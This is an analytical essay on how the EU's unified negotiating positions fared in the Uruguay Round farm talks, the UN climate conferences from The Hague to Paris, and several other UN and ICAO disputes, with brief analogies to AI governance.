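The Uruguay Round of world trade talks (1986 to 1993) is a good test of these ideas because the Community changed how it made decisions partway through. Meunier's *Divided but United* reconstructs the agriculture negotiations. The United States wanted to reduce the export subsidies and import barriers of the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP), the Community's system of farm support. Britain and the Netherlands paid more into the CAP than they got back, and hoped outside pressure would lower its cost. France, the world's second-largest farm exporter, wanted to keep the system, and Germany, Italy, Belgium and Ireland also favoured protection to some extent.

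In July 1987 the United States proposed ending all farm subsidies by 2000. The Community could agree only to offer some reduction in support, and it insisted that the CAP was not negotiable. A ministerial meeting in 1988 failed. At another in Brussels in December 1990, Sweden's agriculture minister proposed cutting export subsidies, import restrictions and domestic support by 30% over five years. The United States accepted this as a compromise. Ray MacSharry, the European commissioner for agriculture, tried to work with the proposal, but it went beyond the Commission's mandate and the meeting collapsed.

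The members then reformed the Common Agricultural Policy in May 1992, partly because it was costing too much. They lowered the prices they guaranteed to farmers, paid them compensation, and took some land out of production. European officials presented this as the most they could concede. The Americans recognised the tactic and refused to treat an internal European agreement as a limit on the talks. But the reform eased the deadlock, because it gave the Commission a new and fairly vague mandate.

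That autumn the United States threatened a 200% tariff on $300 million of European food unless the Community reduced its oilseed production. It chose French products, along with some German and Italian ones, to increase the pressure on France. At talks in Chicago in early November, MacSharry brought in a surprise guest, John Gummer, the British minister chairing the Community's agriculture council. Gummer had come in secret, and he assured the Americans that the Community would back a deal. That evening Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, told MacSharry that the proposed deal exceeded the mandate and would fail in Brussels. MacSharry resigned but returned to his post within days.

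MacSharry and Frans Andriessen, the commissioner for external relations, reached an agreement later that month at Blair House, the US government's guest house in Washington. *Corn Gluten Feed and Malt-Barley Sprouts Exchange of Letters* (Andriessen, 1992) includes the resulting changes to the draft world trade agreement. Governments would cut their spending on export subsidies by 36% and the volume of subsidised exports by 21%, both from 1986–90 levels. The earlier draft had required a 24% cut in volume. Domestic support would fall by 20% from 1986–88 levels, but direct payments to farmers under schemes that limited production were exempt. A "peace clause" protected subsidies that met these terms from most legal challenges.

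Most members supported the deal, but the way the Commission had reached it caused resentment. For a week, the only specific text the governments had was a two-page American press release. On 4 December, two weeks after the agreement, Andriessen was still promising to give the US trade representative a text on export subsidies the following week.

France said that the deal went beyond the 1992 reform. By law it couldn't block the agreement alone, because decisions on trade in goods required only a qualified majority. But it threatened to invoke the Luxembourg Compromise, an informal understanding from 1966 that a member could veto a decision affecting its vital national interests. Nobody could be sure whether this would work, because the other members had overruled the first two attempts to use the compromise, in 1981 and 1982, but had since accepted its use four times in farm disputes. American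 officials followed the legal arguments closely.

The Blair House agreement was a major issue in the French election of March 1993, and the new centre-right government spent the following months looking for allies. In May, agriculture ministers raised the payments to farmers for idle land, and France accepted the oilseeds part of the deal. Belgium and Ireland supported its other demands. In late August the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, called the agreement unacceptable in its present form. This surprised his government, whose foreign minister had opposed any changes two days earlier.

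France also tried to negotiate with the United States directly. The Americans refused because the Commission's position was closer to theirs than France's was. This fits the model, since an outsider that wants a bloc to change prefers to deal with the majority. The trade bulletin SUNS (1993) reported that the US government and the head of the GATT insisted that the Blair House agreement could not change.

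On 20 September, 35 European trade, farm and foreign ministers met to settle the matter. They agreed to seek "clarification" of Blair House, a word that let the Commission deny it was renegotiating. Jean Puech, the French farm minister, said France didn't want to have "either to accept or reject everything", according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The ministers gave Leon Brittan, who had taken over the trade negotiations, no new mandate, but decided to monitor the talks constantly. They would also approve the final results by consensus, which in practice gave France its veto. In October they asked the Commission for a written report every two weeks.

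The US president's authority to submit a trade agreement to Congress for a yes-or-no vote would expire on 15 December. The US government agreed to change parts of the farm deal rather than risk losing the whole round, and the two sides settled in early December.

| | Blair House, November 1992 | Revised deal, December 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in spending on export subsidies | 36% | 36% |
| Cut in volume of subsidised exports | 21% | 21% |
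| Starting level for export cuts | 1986–90 | 1991–92 |
| Length of peace clause | 6 years | 9 years |
| Minimum import requirements | by individual product | by product group |

Exports had been higher in 1991–92, so the new starting level let the Community export an additional 8 million tons of grain. Under the changed import rules, for example, a country whose maize imports reached 5% of its total cereal consumption would not have to import any other cereal, according to India Environment Portal's *An appeasement for French farmers* (1994). Replying to a parliamentary question from the deputy Georges Sarre (1993), the French government welcomed the reopening of Blair House and called the farm results largely satisfactory.

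The talks support Meunier's account fairly well. The members, the opponent and the issue were the same throughout, and the terms moved towards France after it regained a veto. But the model predicts that the result will match what the most reluctant member prefers, and France still had to accept the cuts of 36% and 21%. Other things had also changed, including the governments in Paris and Washington and the German position. France also got its veto back by campaigning for it, so the new voting rule partly resulted from how strongly France felt.

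The Community got better terms, but in doing so it hurt the standing of its negotiator, the Commission. Peter Cook, Australia's trade minister, questioned the Commission's credibility if it "cannot deliver on the outcome of a negotiation". The struggle over control continued after the round. Meunier and Nicolaïdis (1999), in *Who Speaks for Europe?*, describe how the members chose to take back some of the authority over trade they had given up.

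### Paemen's complaints and Meunier's reply

Hugo Paemen, the Community's chief negotiator in the Uruguay Round, thought its institutions were a handicap. Meunier summarises his three complaints:

1. The common position tends to be the lowest common denominator of what the members want, so the negotiator has few new ideas or concessions to offer in exchange for similar ones.
2. The members debate their limits in meetings that quickly leak, so the other side knows the Community's minimum terms.
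3. The negotiator has to keep going back to the members, which makes it hard to act quickly in the last hours, when parties usually settle.

Meunier replies that each of these flaws can be useful when the bloc is defending its own policy. A position at the lowest common denominator gives the most reluctant member the weight of the whole Community. The other side can see the bloc's limit, so it knows that asking for more is pointless. And a negotiator who can't agree to anything without consulting the members can make a convincing final offer.

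Paemen and Meunier are partly discussing different goals. Paemen wanted to make attractive offers and conclude agreements, whereas Meunier asks how little the other side can extract. They also have different tactics in mind. Paemen wanted to make the Community's minimum look higher than it was, a bluff that leaks would ruin. Schelling's tactic is to set a minimum that is actually high and let everyone see it, so leaks help.

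Visible divisions helped the Community only when the Americans believed that the dissenting member could block a deal. In November 1992 they saw Delors and MacSharry fall out while France's power to veto was in doubt, so they increased the pressure. A year later, after the ministers had agreed to decide by consensus, the same French opposition won concessions. Paemen's complaint about the last hours also seems weaker here, because Brittan got better terms even though he had to go almost straight from the negotiating room to the ministers for approval. But his opponent had a firm deadline, so this doesn't show that a slow procedure is usually an advantage.

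### How far the model's assumptions hold

Meunier's model greatly simplifies negotiations, as the article acknowledges. It considers members' preferences on a single issue, but most large negotiations cover several. France agreed to farm talks in 1985 only because the round would also cover services and investment. A member that wants a farm cut of 2 may accept 4 if it gains enough on other issues.

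Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. In both governments, a minority already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and the package helped that minority win. Internal division made agreement easier in this case because it gave each side allies in the other's government. A bloc that sets a narrow position on every issue in advance may lose such opportunities. Putnam warns that if each interest group sets the position on the issue it cares about most, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad.

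The model also assumes that everyone knows what each member wants. But Kohl's statement in August 1993 surprised even German ministries, and Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged each other's domestic politics. Since negotiators have good reason to exaggerate their constraints, the other side may not believe a real one. The other side can verify a veto written into a treaty more easily than a claim about angry voters, so formal rules are probably a more convincing constraint than domestic politics.

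Even if everyone knows the members' preferences, the result depends on who makes the last offer. In the example, a unanimous bloc offers the outsider 2 and refuses to move, but the outsider may get more if it can make the final offer instead. A member that wants a cut of 2, and dislikes a cut that is too large as much as one that is too small, would accept a cut of just under 4 rather than stay at 0. Meunier partly avoids this problem by assuming that governments prefer too little change to too much. That is plausible for farm subsidies, where the losers from a cut protest loudly, but it isn't true of every issue.

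Treating the opponent as a single actor ignores the possibility that both sides are bound by internal constraints. Many American farm groups thought the United States had already conceded too much in the Blair House agreement. If the bloc can't go above 2 and the other side's legislature won't accept less than 3, there is no deal, even though the bloc's other members and the outsider's government would all have preferred one.

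Finally, the model leaves out side payments, which are concessions on other matters in return for a government's consent. In the farm talks, France got higher payments for idle land, and Germany dropped its long-standing opposition to giving the Commission more power to impose duties on unfairly cheap imports. Such concessions can save agreements that a veto would otherwise stop, but the other members bear much of the burden. They also give governments a reason to threaten to veto things they don't mind. Meunier cites Spain, which threatened in 1994 to block Austria, Finland and Sweden from joining the Union unless Spanish boats could fish in British and Irish waters.

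## Room to move and time for outreach: climate talks from The Hague to Paris

In the Uruguay Round farm talks, the Community was mostly protecting its own policy. In climate talks the EU has usually wanted other countries to change theirs, and in Meunier's model a common position adds little leverage there. The members also settle their climate position by consensus. Between 2000 and 2015 the EU took a common position to a series of UN climate conferences and got very different results, although the forum and the subject barely changed. (The bloc itself grew from 15 members to 28.)

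### The Hague and the rescue of the Kyoto Protocol

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. They agreed on national targets but left the rules for meeting them vague, so in Reiner's (2001) view they had only "postponed disagreement".

Governments met in The Hague in November 2000 to write those rules. The main dispute was over "sinks", meaning forests and farmland that absorb carbon dioxide. The United States had promised to cut its emissions by 7% and wanted to count this absorption toward the cut. Many European governments saw that as a way to avoid real reductions.

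On the last night, John Prescott, Britain's deputy prime minister, offered a compromise. India Environment Portal's *Hold up* reports that British and American sources traced it to a long telephone call between Bill Clinton and Tony Blair. A small group of American and European delegates worked on it through the night and reached a tentative agreement by morning. Germany, France, Denmark and others then rejected the agreement despite significant American concessions (Ghazi 2000, *Talks on climate change collapse in acrimony*), and the conference ended without a deal.

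Prescott had much the same problem as the Commission at Blair House. A small group could agree quickly because it left most of the members out, but this also meant it couldn't promise that they would accept the result. But a better procedure might not have saved this deal, because the governments that rejected it disliked its content. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, told the European Parliament that the last proposals would have weakened the cuts promised in Kyoto (Agence Europe's *Mrs Wallström explains to EP failure in The Hague* (2000)). Many EU countries preferred no deal to a meaningless one, according to The Japan Times' *Lack of leadership doomed climate talks* (2000).

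It is also unclear how much difference the failure made. George W. Bush became US president two months later and rejected the protocol in March 2001. He might well have abandoned a deal from The Hague too.

The EU then tried to bring the protocol into force without the United States. This required ratification by at least 55 countries, including developed countries that had produced at least 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%. The other developed countries could reach about 64% with Russia but only 47% without it, so the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

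*The EU and the progressive alliance negotiating in Durban* (Van Schaik, 2012) describes how the EU kept the protocol alive. The EU worked with developing countries to reach an agreement on the rules in Bonn in 2001, and it persuaded Japan, Canada and Russia to stay in. It also reportedly made its support for Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization conditional on Russia ratifying the protocol. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

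Unity probably added leverage here. The EU negotiates on trade as one party, so it could offer Russia something no member could have offered alone. But the treaty it saved was narrow. The United States stayed out, China and India had no binding targets, and by the end the protocol covered only 14% of emissions, according to Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone (2023), in *Bad COP and Not Much "Hopenhagen"*.

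### What the EU wanted from Copenhagen

Kyoto's targets ran only to 2012, and in December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to agree on what should follow. The EU wanted a single, legally binding treaty to cover all large emitters and keep global warming below 2°C.

The EU had built this position over almost three years. In 2007 national leaders committed it to cutting emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did, and offered to raise the cut to 30% if others made similar efforts. In January 2009 the Commission published its proposal for a global treaty, and the Council adopted many elements of it. Sweden, which held the Council's rotating presidency later that year, visited every member government to work through the difficult points.

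Some disagreements survived all of this, and Groen and Niemann (2013), in *The European Union at the Copenhagen Climate Negotiations*, show how the members wrote around them:

- **The 30% offer.** Italy and Poland openly opposed it, with quieter support from other Eastern European members. Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands were among those that wanted deeper cuts.
- **"Hot air".** Eastern European countries held spare emission allowances because their heavy industry had shrunk after communism. They wanted to keep these after 2012. The common position promised only to "further consider options".
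- **Money for developing countries.** Several richer members were ready to name a sum, but poorer ones resisted because of the financial crisis. The common position promised a "fair share" without giving a figure.

The 30% offer was the EU's main bargaining chip on emissions, but a weak one. The EU produced about 13% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005, so an extra cut of ten percentage points amounted to little more than 1% of global emissions. In return, other developed countries had to make "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries had to contribute "adequately". Outsiders also had reason to doubt that the EU would deliver, since some members were publicly arguing against the offer. The EU never considered the conditions met, and it kept its formal 2020 target at 20%.

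### Who wrote the Copenhagen Accord

Other governments were making their own plans. In mid-November, Asia-Pacific leaders including Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to treat Copenhagen as a step towards a deal rather than the end point. Later that month Brazil, South Africa, India and China, known as the BASIC countries, met in Beijing. They drafted an accord and agreed to walk out together if developed countries pushed them to accept more than they were willing to.

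The conference went badly from the start. On the second day, the press published a draft that the Danish hosts had prepared in secret with a small group of countries. Many developing countries thought it favoured rich countries, and they spent much of the next week blocking attempts to negotiate in smaller groups. By the time national leaders arrived, the official text was several hundred pages long and full of unresolved passages.

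The Danes then brought fewer than 30 leaders together in a private room. Fredrik Reinfeldt, the Swedish prime minister, and José Manuel Barroso, the Commission's president, were there to represent the EU, but the leaders of Germany, France and Britain did most of the talking for Europe. They wanted an ambitious result and went ahead without the more reluctant EU members.

China eventually asked for a break to confer with the other BASIC countries. Obama walked in on their meeting, by his own account accidentally, and refused to leave until they had an agreement. Nobody invited the EU, and according to Dannecker and colleagues, the Europeans realised only slowly that they would have no part in the final text. Obama announced the deal to the press and flew home, and a few countries led by Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua prevented the conference from formally adopting it. After a night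 of argument, delegates agreed to "take note" of it.

| What the EU wanted | What the Copenhagen Accord contained |
|---|---|
| Warming below 2°C | The 2°C goal |
| A legally binding treaty | Political commitments, not binding in law |
| Cuts of 25–40% by developed countries by 2020, from 1990 levels | National pledges, with each country choosing its own |
| Developing countries 15–30% below their expected emissions by 2020 | National pledges, with each country choosing its own |
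| A global cut of at least 50% by 2050 | No figure |

*The EU as a Global Leader* (Groen, Niemann and Oberthür, 2012) concludes that the EU achieved hardly any of its goals at Copenhagen. *Building the 2c Coalition* (2010), a discussion paper from the climate policy organisation E3G, credits Europe with much of the Copenhagen Accord's useful content, including the 2°C goal, $30 billion in early climate finance for developing countries, and a promise of $100 billion a year later. Both assessments can be right, because a bloc can shape parts of a text during two years of preparation and still have no say over its final form. About 140 countries endorsed the accord within a year, and its system of national pledges later became the basis of the Paris Agreement.

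EU members disagreed about whether Copenhagen had been a failure. France, Britain, Sweden and the Commission were disappointed, but Italy and the Central and Eastern European members were fairly satisfied with the weaker outcome. So counting Copenhagen as a defeat for "the EU" means judging it by an official position that some members had never much liked.

### Four explanations for the EU's isolation

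The most familiar explanation is disunity. It fits the question of money best, because the EU had money and other countries wanted it. Most EU negotiators wanted to make a generous offer at the start, but the members couldn't agree on one. Disunity explains less about emissions, because the EU already had the most ambitious position of any major party, and a united demand for even deeper cuts would have moved it further from everyone else.

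A related explanation is that the EU was too rigid. Its negotiators could not depart from the common position until every member agreed, and coordination meetings, sometimes more than one a day, produced no significant changes. The EU also had no fallback plan, though the conference was clearly not going to produce a binding treaty. A more flexible EU might have stayed involved in drafting the final text, but it would have had to accept less, and there is little sign that the United States or China would have accepted more as a result.

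The criticism that the EU did too little outreach is more damaging, because outreach was within its control. E3G argues that Europe put too much effort into 20-page statements of its position and too little into winning over other governments with short, simple messages. The position itself made outreach harder, because the EU wanted to replace the Kyoto Protocol, which developing countries valued because it bound rich countries and not them. Small island states and many of the poorest countries were natural allies, since they also wanted an ambitious, binding treaty. But many developing countries saw the EU as siding with the United States.

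The remaining explanation is that the EU's goals were too far from those of the major emitters. The US offered to cut emissions by 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, which was only about 4% below the EU's baseline of 1990. Obama would have needed Congress to approve a binding treaty, and a climate bill had stalled in the Senate. China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. If its economy grew by 8% a year over that period, it would become 3.2 times as large, so total emissions would still rise by roughly 75–90%.

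These explanations overlap, since disagreement among the members made the EU's position rigid and used up time that diplomats could have spent on other countries. Groen and colleagues give the most weight to the external setting. They doubt that even a highly united EU could have changed the American and Chinese positions, and the size of the gap makes this convincing. But the gap better explains the lack of a binding treaty than the EU's lack of allies when the talks broke down. The EU's handling of the Kyoto Protocol seems at least as important a reason why it had so few.

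Europe is in a similar position on frontier AI. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, so Europe can't offer much by promising to restrain itself.

### Cancún and the problem of measuring success

A year later, governments met again in Cancún, Mexico. The EU got most of what it asked for, which makes the two conferences useful to compare.

Groen and colleagues judged the EU's leadership partly by whether its goals served a widely recognised purpose, which they assessed by comparing the goals with what climate scientists said was necessary to keep warming below 2°C. They also compared the goals EU ministers published before each conference with what the conference decided. To explain the results, they looked at whether the members wanted the same things, whether EU procedures or side deals could settle their differences, and whether everyone then kept to the common position.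 They also considered what other countries wanted and how much political attention the talks attracted. They made qualitative judgements from documents, press reports and interviews rather than calculating scores.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| EU's main aim | A binding treaty with emission cuts for all large emitters | Practical decisions to carry out the Copenhagen Accord |
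| Members' views on the 30% target and finance | Divided | Still divided |
| Unity during the talks | Limited | Much greater |
| EU's view of the Kyoto Protocol | Replace it | Willing to consider a second round of targets |
| Goals achieved | Hardly any | Most |

The members' underlying preferences had barely changed. They became more united because the issues that divided them were no longer prominent on the agenda, so their unity depended partly on what other countries wanted to discuss. It is hard to say that unity caused the better result, because a modest agenda would have made both more likely. Groen and colleagues say that their comparison can't establish cause.

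The measure of success is also flawed because it can rise simply when the EU asks for less. Suppose the EU asks for a cut of 80 units at one conference and gets 30, then asks for 30 at the next and gets all of it. Its success rate rises from 38% to 100%, although the cut is the same size. The Cancún goals were also worded quite generally, which made them easier to meet.

Besides lowering its demands, the EU became more open on Kyoto, which gave it something to discuss with developing countries. It also joined the Cartagena Dialogue, an informal group of about 30 developed and developing countries that wanted an ambitious agreement.

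That group grew out of the last days of Copenhagen. Pete Betts, Britain's lead negotiator, and Robert Owen Jones, the head of the Australian delegation, invited negotiators with fairly moderate positions to talk privately. One topic was how often countries should report their emissions, which two weeks of formal debate had failed to settle. Developed countries had insisted on every three years and several developing countries on every six. In the private talks, small island states explained that they lacked the money and technical staff to report more often. The group could then discuss exemptions for small countries and help for those that needed it. Talks on reporting AI incidents could easily stall for the same reason, if governments without technical staff oppose a duty they can't perform.

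These conversations came too late to affect the Copenhagen Accord, and they depended a good deal on how much other negotiators liked and trusted Betts. But they clearly show that outreach can do things a better-drafted common position can't.

### Durban: a smaller request and more allies

At Durban in 2011, the EU asked for a "roadmap", an agreement to negotiate a new treaty covering all the major emitters by a fixed date. In return, it offered to accept a second round of targets under the Kyoto Protocol.

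The members had argued about whether to attach this condition. Belgium and Sweden were among those that wanted to support Kyoto unconditionally, to regain the trust of poorer countries. Doing so would add few obligations, because the EU had already written its 20% cut into law. The Commission and the larger members wanted to use Kyoto as a bargaining chip, and they won. It was a better bargaining chip than the 30% offer had been, because China and India had specifically asked for Kyoto to continue, the EU could deliver it, and no other large emitter was likely to.

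The EU worked closely with the Alliance of Small Island States, the group of least developed countries and other members of the Cartagena Dialogue. Brazil and other Latin American countries joined them, which helped bring in the United States. China didn't want the blame for a failure and soon changed sides, leaving India as the main opponent.

The talks ran 36 hours over time and ended with negotiators from the EU, India and a few others standing in a huddle. The EU wanted the roadmap to lead to a protocol or another legal instrument, while India didn't want to commit to a binding result. An American legal adviser reportedly suggested "agreed outcome with legal force", which was vague enough for both sides to accept. Governments were to finish the new agreement by 2015, and it would take effect from 2020.

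The EU's allies had little conventional power. Van Schaik estimates that the EU and its main partners produced 15.6% of global emissions in 2005, and the EU alone produced about 12%. The partners added legitimacy. India and China had often presented themselves as speaking for the developing world, which was much harder when the poorest and most vulnerable countries sided with Europe. An alliance like this works only if the large states care about their reputation with the smaller ones.

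Van Schaik's account relies on interviews with more than 15 officials from EU governments, the Commission and the EU's allies. They could describe their own strategy well but were less likely to know why China and India gave way. The modest aim also made agreement easier, since Durban produced a promise to negotiate but no new cuts from the large emitters.

The EU had also become more flexible in how it organised its negotiators. The rotating presidency was formally in charge, but a small team of experienced officials from the Commission and the most active members handled much of the daily work. Van Schaik thinks this confused outsiders but worked rather well.

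The alliance was not secure, however. The island states and least developed countries wanted the EU to make deeper cuts and provide more money, and the EU's members couldn't agree to either. A bloc may need internal agreement to meet the expectations its outreach creates.

### Paris and the agreement between the United States and China

The Paris Agreement of 2015 was the treaty that countries had promised at Durban. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C. Every country must submit a plan for its emissions and report on its progress, but each government chooses its own target, and the targets are not legally binding.

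*The European Union's Strategic Turn in Climate Diplomacy* (Schunz, 2021) compares how the EU dealt with China, the United States and India before and after the 2009 Copenhagen summit. Before the summit, the EU was mostly "talking at" them, promoting its own emissions trading system as a model and paying little attention to what they wanted. In 2005 it offered India a climate partnership based on the draft it had used for China, and India agreed only to a much weaker version.

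After Copenhagen, the EU held parallel talks with each of the three and linked them to the UN negotiations. It learned that China would not accept targets set by an international body but might accept a treaty built on national targets. It combined these talks with practical projects, such as helping China develop emissions trading. It also lowered its demands and now expected other countries to make "fair and ambitious" contributions of their own choosing.

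The most important bilateral talks were between the United States and China, without the EU. In November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping announced a deal in which the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025 and China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Both countries also backed a treaty based on national pledges. This largely settled the form of the Paris Agreement a year before the conference.

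The EU and its allies focused on what the agreement would require beyond those pledges. In Paris they formed the High Ambition Coalition, which grew to more than 100 countries, many of them small, poor or especially vulnerable to climate change. Its best-known leader was Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands. The coalition pushed for a strong temperature goal and for regular reviews that would lead countries to raise their targets. In the last days of the talks, the United States and Brazil asked to join. Their requests put pressure on China and India, which were still outside the coalition.

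It is hard to say how much European diplomacy contributed to the result. The US–China deal had causes that had little to do with Europe. China's growth was slowing and its economy was shifting away from heavy industry, while Obama had found ways to regulate emissions without Congress. Without that deal, the High Ambition Coalition would probably have faced the same opposition that the EU met at Copenhagen in 2009. The EU had also given up the centrally agreed, legally binding targets it had wanted there, so part of the apparent convergence was the EU moving towards the US and China.

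But the United States and China had not agreed on everything, and the coalition seems to have made a real difference to the temperature goal and the review system. Schunz claims only that the EU helped create the conditions in which the large emitters could converge. This seems about right, though Schunz relies on documents, interviews and observation of the talks, which can't show what Paris would have produced without the EU's change of approach.

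EU members could still conduct their own diplomacy alongside the common position. Germany and France made their own clean-energy deals with India before the conference, and France supported India's plan for an international solar alliance. The EU could then be firmer with India in the UN talks without isolating it entirely from Europe.

### Unity without influence at the Human Rights Council

In the climate cases, unity changed along with goals and strategy. The UN Human Rights Council is a simpler case because the EU was consistently united there. Smith (2010), in *The European Union at the Human Rights Council*, found that EU members acted more cohesively in the Council than in earlier UN human rights bodies but still had quite limited influence. In a report for the European Parliament the same year, Smith explained that other blocs dominated the agenda and the results.

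Voting arithmetic accounts for some of this. African and Asian states hold 26 of the Council's 47 seats, so even if every EU member on the Council votes the same way, they need many votes from other regions to win.

Agreeing on a common position also takes time. In *Europe's UN human rights problem*, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, counted about 1,000 EU coordination meetings a year in New York alone, or roughly four every working day. EU members hadn't split on a human rights vote in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council since 2005, yet the think tank saw clear signs that their influence was declining. Smith (2006) had already argued in *Speaking with one voice* that the energy members spent on agreeing among themselves restricted their influence at the UN.

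The number of meetings doesn't prove that coordination caused the decline. Countries that oppose European human rights policy might have done so regardless of how EU diplomats spent their time. But the meetings do take up hours, mostly for people who could otherwise be talking to other delegations.

### One message from several voices

A bloc could try to keep the benefits of a common position while letting its members present it in their own ways. Jagdhuber and Kaunert examined this possibility in the case of the 2015 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On each of four issues, they assessed what the EU got into the draft final document and which unwelcome proposals it kept out.

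| Issue | EU message | How members presented it | Division among all participants | Result for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy | Shared | Uniformly | Low | Got its main points and kept out unwelcome ones |
| Non-proliferation | Shared | With different emphases | High | Both sides got some of what they wanted |
| Disarmament | None | Separately | High | Gained little but kept out unwelcome terms |
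| Zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East | Shared | Uniformly | High | Arab and non-aligned states got nearly everything |

On non-proliferation, all the members wanted stronger inspections to be the standard. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, stressed stopping their spread, while Poland gave equal weight to disarmament and peaceful uses. Jagdhuber and Kaunert think this variety kept the talks from splitting into two camps and gave moderate countries room to compromise. On the Middle East, by contrast, the members all repeated the agreed language, and the other side refused to move.

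The comparison is suggestive, but one issue of each type is very little evidence. Each member gave its own speech on the Middle East too, so "one voice" here means similar wording rather than a single speaker. The members also had nothing new to offer on that issue. They all wanted to continue a process that had been stuck for years, and more varied speeches might not have made that message any more attractive. The conference never adopted the draft, including its compromise on non-proliferation, because Britain, the United States and Canada rejected the section on the Middle East.

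The climate talks also give the idea some support. As a British negotiator, Betts could bring moderate countries together without waiting for a new EU mandate. But Europe also had several representatives at the end of the Copenhagen talks, when the German, French and British leaders took over. Their governments wanted an ambitious result and were ready to offer money, but they could not commit the other EU members to a 30% emissions cut.

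## When partners resist or isolate a united bloc

At Copenhagen the EU was a bystander to the final deal, but nobody had organised against it. Some critics of common positions make a stronger claim, that unity itself provokes opposition, because other states feel threatened or lectured when a large group arrives with a finished text. To test the claim, it helps to separate three things that outsiders may be objecting to:

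- **The bloc's existence.** They don't want a group of states to have a standing of its own next to ordinary states.
- **Its method.** They object to how the bloc went about it, such as whom it consulted, whether it was willing to amend its text, or whether it passed a law first and negotiated afterwards.
- **Its demands.** They dislike what the bloc wants, or think it offers too little in return.

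Partners may object to a bloc's existence, its method or its demand, but only the first is an objection to unity itself. A bloc can change its method and stay united. Splitting up shouldn't help much if the objection is to the demand, since 27 governments asking separately for the same thing would probably get the same answer. Outsiders' accounts of their motives are not always reliable, so it also helps to look at what made the resistance ease.

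### Speaking rights at the UN

The EU's 2010 bid for more rights in the UN General Assembly is the best evidence for the claim, because the EU was asking other states to recognise it as a bloc. The EU wanted to regain its early place in debates, which it had lost under the Lisbon Treaty. Before the treaty, the country holding the rotating presidency spoke for the EU, and by custom it spoke early. To give Europe a single voice, the treaty gave that job to the EU's own diplomats. They represented an observer rather than a state, so they had to wait until UN member states and the major groups had spoken.

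According to Blavoukos and colleagues, the EU circulated its draft resolution during the summer recess and wanted the new rights in place when the next session opened in September. It consulted large states and the representatives of regional organisations but largely ignored small states. On 14 September a group of mostly African, Caribbean and Pacific states successfully moved to postpone the matter.

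Their objection was partly about status. Small states have little power at the UN apart from their votes and their formal equality with large states. They feared that if the EU gained nearly the rights of a state, other regional bodies would ask for the same, and the UN would become an "organisation of organisations". The draft made this worse by presenting the EU's advanced integration as the reason it deserved more rights. They also objected to the method, above all the selective consultation.

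The revised text of May 2011 answered both complaints.

| Objection in 2010 | Change by May 2011 |
|---|---|
| The EU would become something like a member state | The text affirmed that only states can be members of the Assembly |
| The EU could expand its rights through custom | The text limited it to the rights listed, with no vote and no candidates for office |
| The EU claimed a special status because of its integration | Other regional organisations with observer status could get the same rights, and all references to the Lisbon Treaty disappeared |
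| The EU had consulted selectively | The EU held two rounds of talks open to every UN member, and met all the regional groups |

Resolution 65/276 then passed with no votes against. The EU's representative also pointed out that if one person spoke for the EU, its members would speak less often and other delegations would have more time.

It is hard to say whether status or method mattered more, because the EU dealt with both at once. Method alone could have decided the 2010 vote. The motion to postpone passed by only five votes, so it would have failed if three supporters had voted against it, and a few weeks of courteous consultation might have persuaded them. But the EU wanted near-unanimous support, and the Caribbean states threatened to vote no even in 2011 unless the text barred the EU from co-sponsoring resolutions. The concern about status was therefore real, but it was also negotiable,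 since almost every state accepted a European bloc with a voice once they knew the exact limits of its rights.

Allied governments could easily repeat this procedural mistake on AI. They might naturally show a draft agreement first to the countries that host leading developers, and to everyone else only when the text was almost final.

### Charging foreign airlines for carbon

The dispute over aviation began with a European law. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol left emissions from international flights to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation. A decade later ICAO still had no binding measure, so the EU decided in 2008 to include aviation in its emissions trading system, under which companies must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From 1 January 2012, airlines of every nationality needed allowances for flights to and from EU airports.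 They received 85% of the allowances free in the first year, which kept the cost low.

Other governments could not accept that the allowances had to cover the whole journey. American airlines argued before the European Court of Justice that only about 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occurred in EU airspace. The court upheld the law in December 2011, on the grounds that it applied only to aircraft using European airports.

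By then other governments had organised. In November 2011 ICAO's council endorsed a declaration by 26 states urging the EU to exempt foreign airlines. In February 2012 more than 20 governments, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures, such as forbidding their airlines to comply, reopening air-service agreements and imposing charges on European carriers. China barred its airlines from taking part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. Airbus and several European airlines then wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain, where Airbus builds its planes, to warn of lost orders and jobs.

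On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" and suspend the charge on flights between Europe and the rest of the world. ICAO's council had just agreed to set up a high-level group on a global scheme, which gave the EU a reason to retreat. The US Congress was not reassured, and two weeks later President Obama signed a law that allowed his transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to comply.

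ICAO's members agreed in 2013 to develop a global measure and adopted one, called CORSIA, in 2016. It requires airlines to offset growth in their emissions above a baseline by paying for reductions elsewhere. It doesn't cap emissions, and participation is voluntary until 2027. The EU kept its own carbon price for flights within Europe.

European officials could argue that their threat pushed ICAO to act after years of delay. The timing supports this, though ICAO had already been discussing a global scheme and might have reached one anyway. Opponents could say that Europe overreached and had to back down. Both accounts fit, because the EU limited the reach of its own law and got a weaker rule that covered many more countries.

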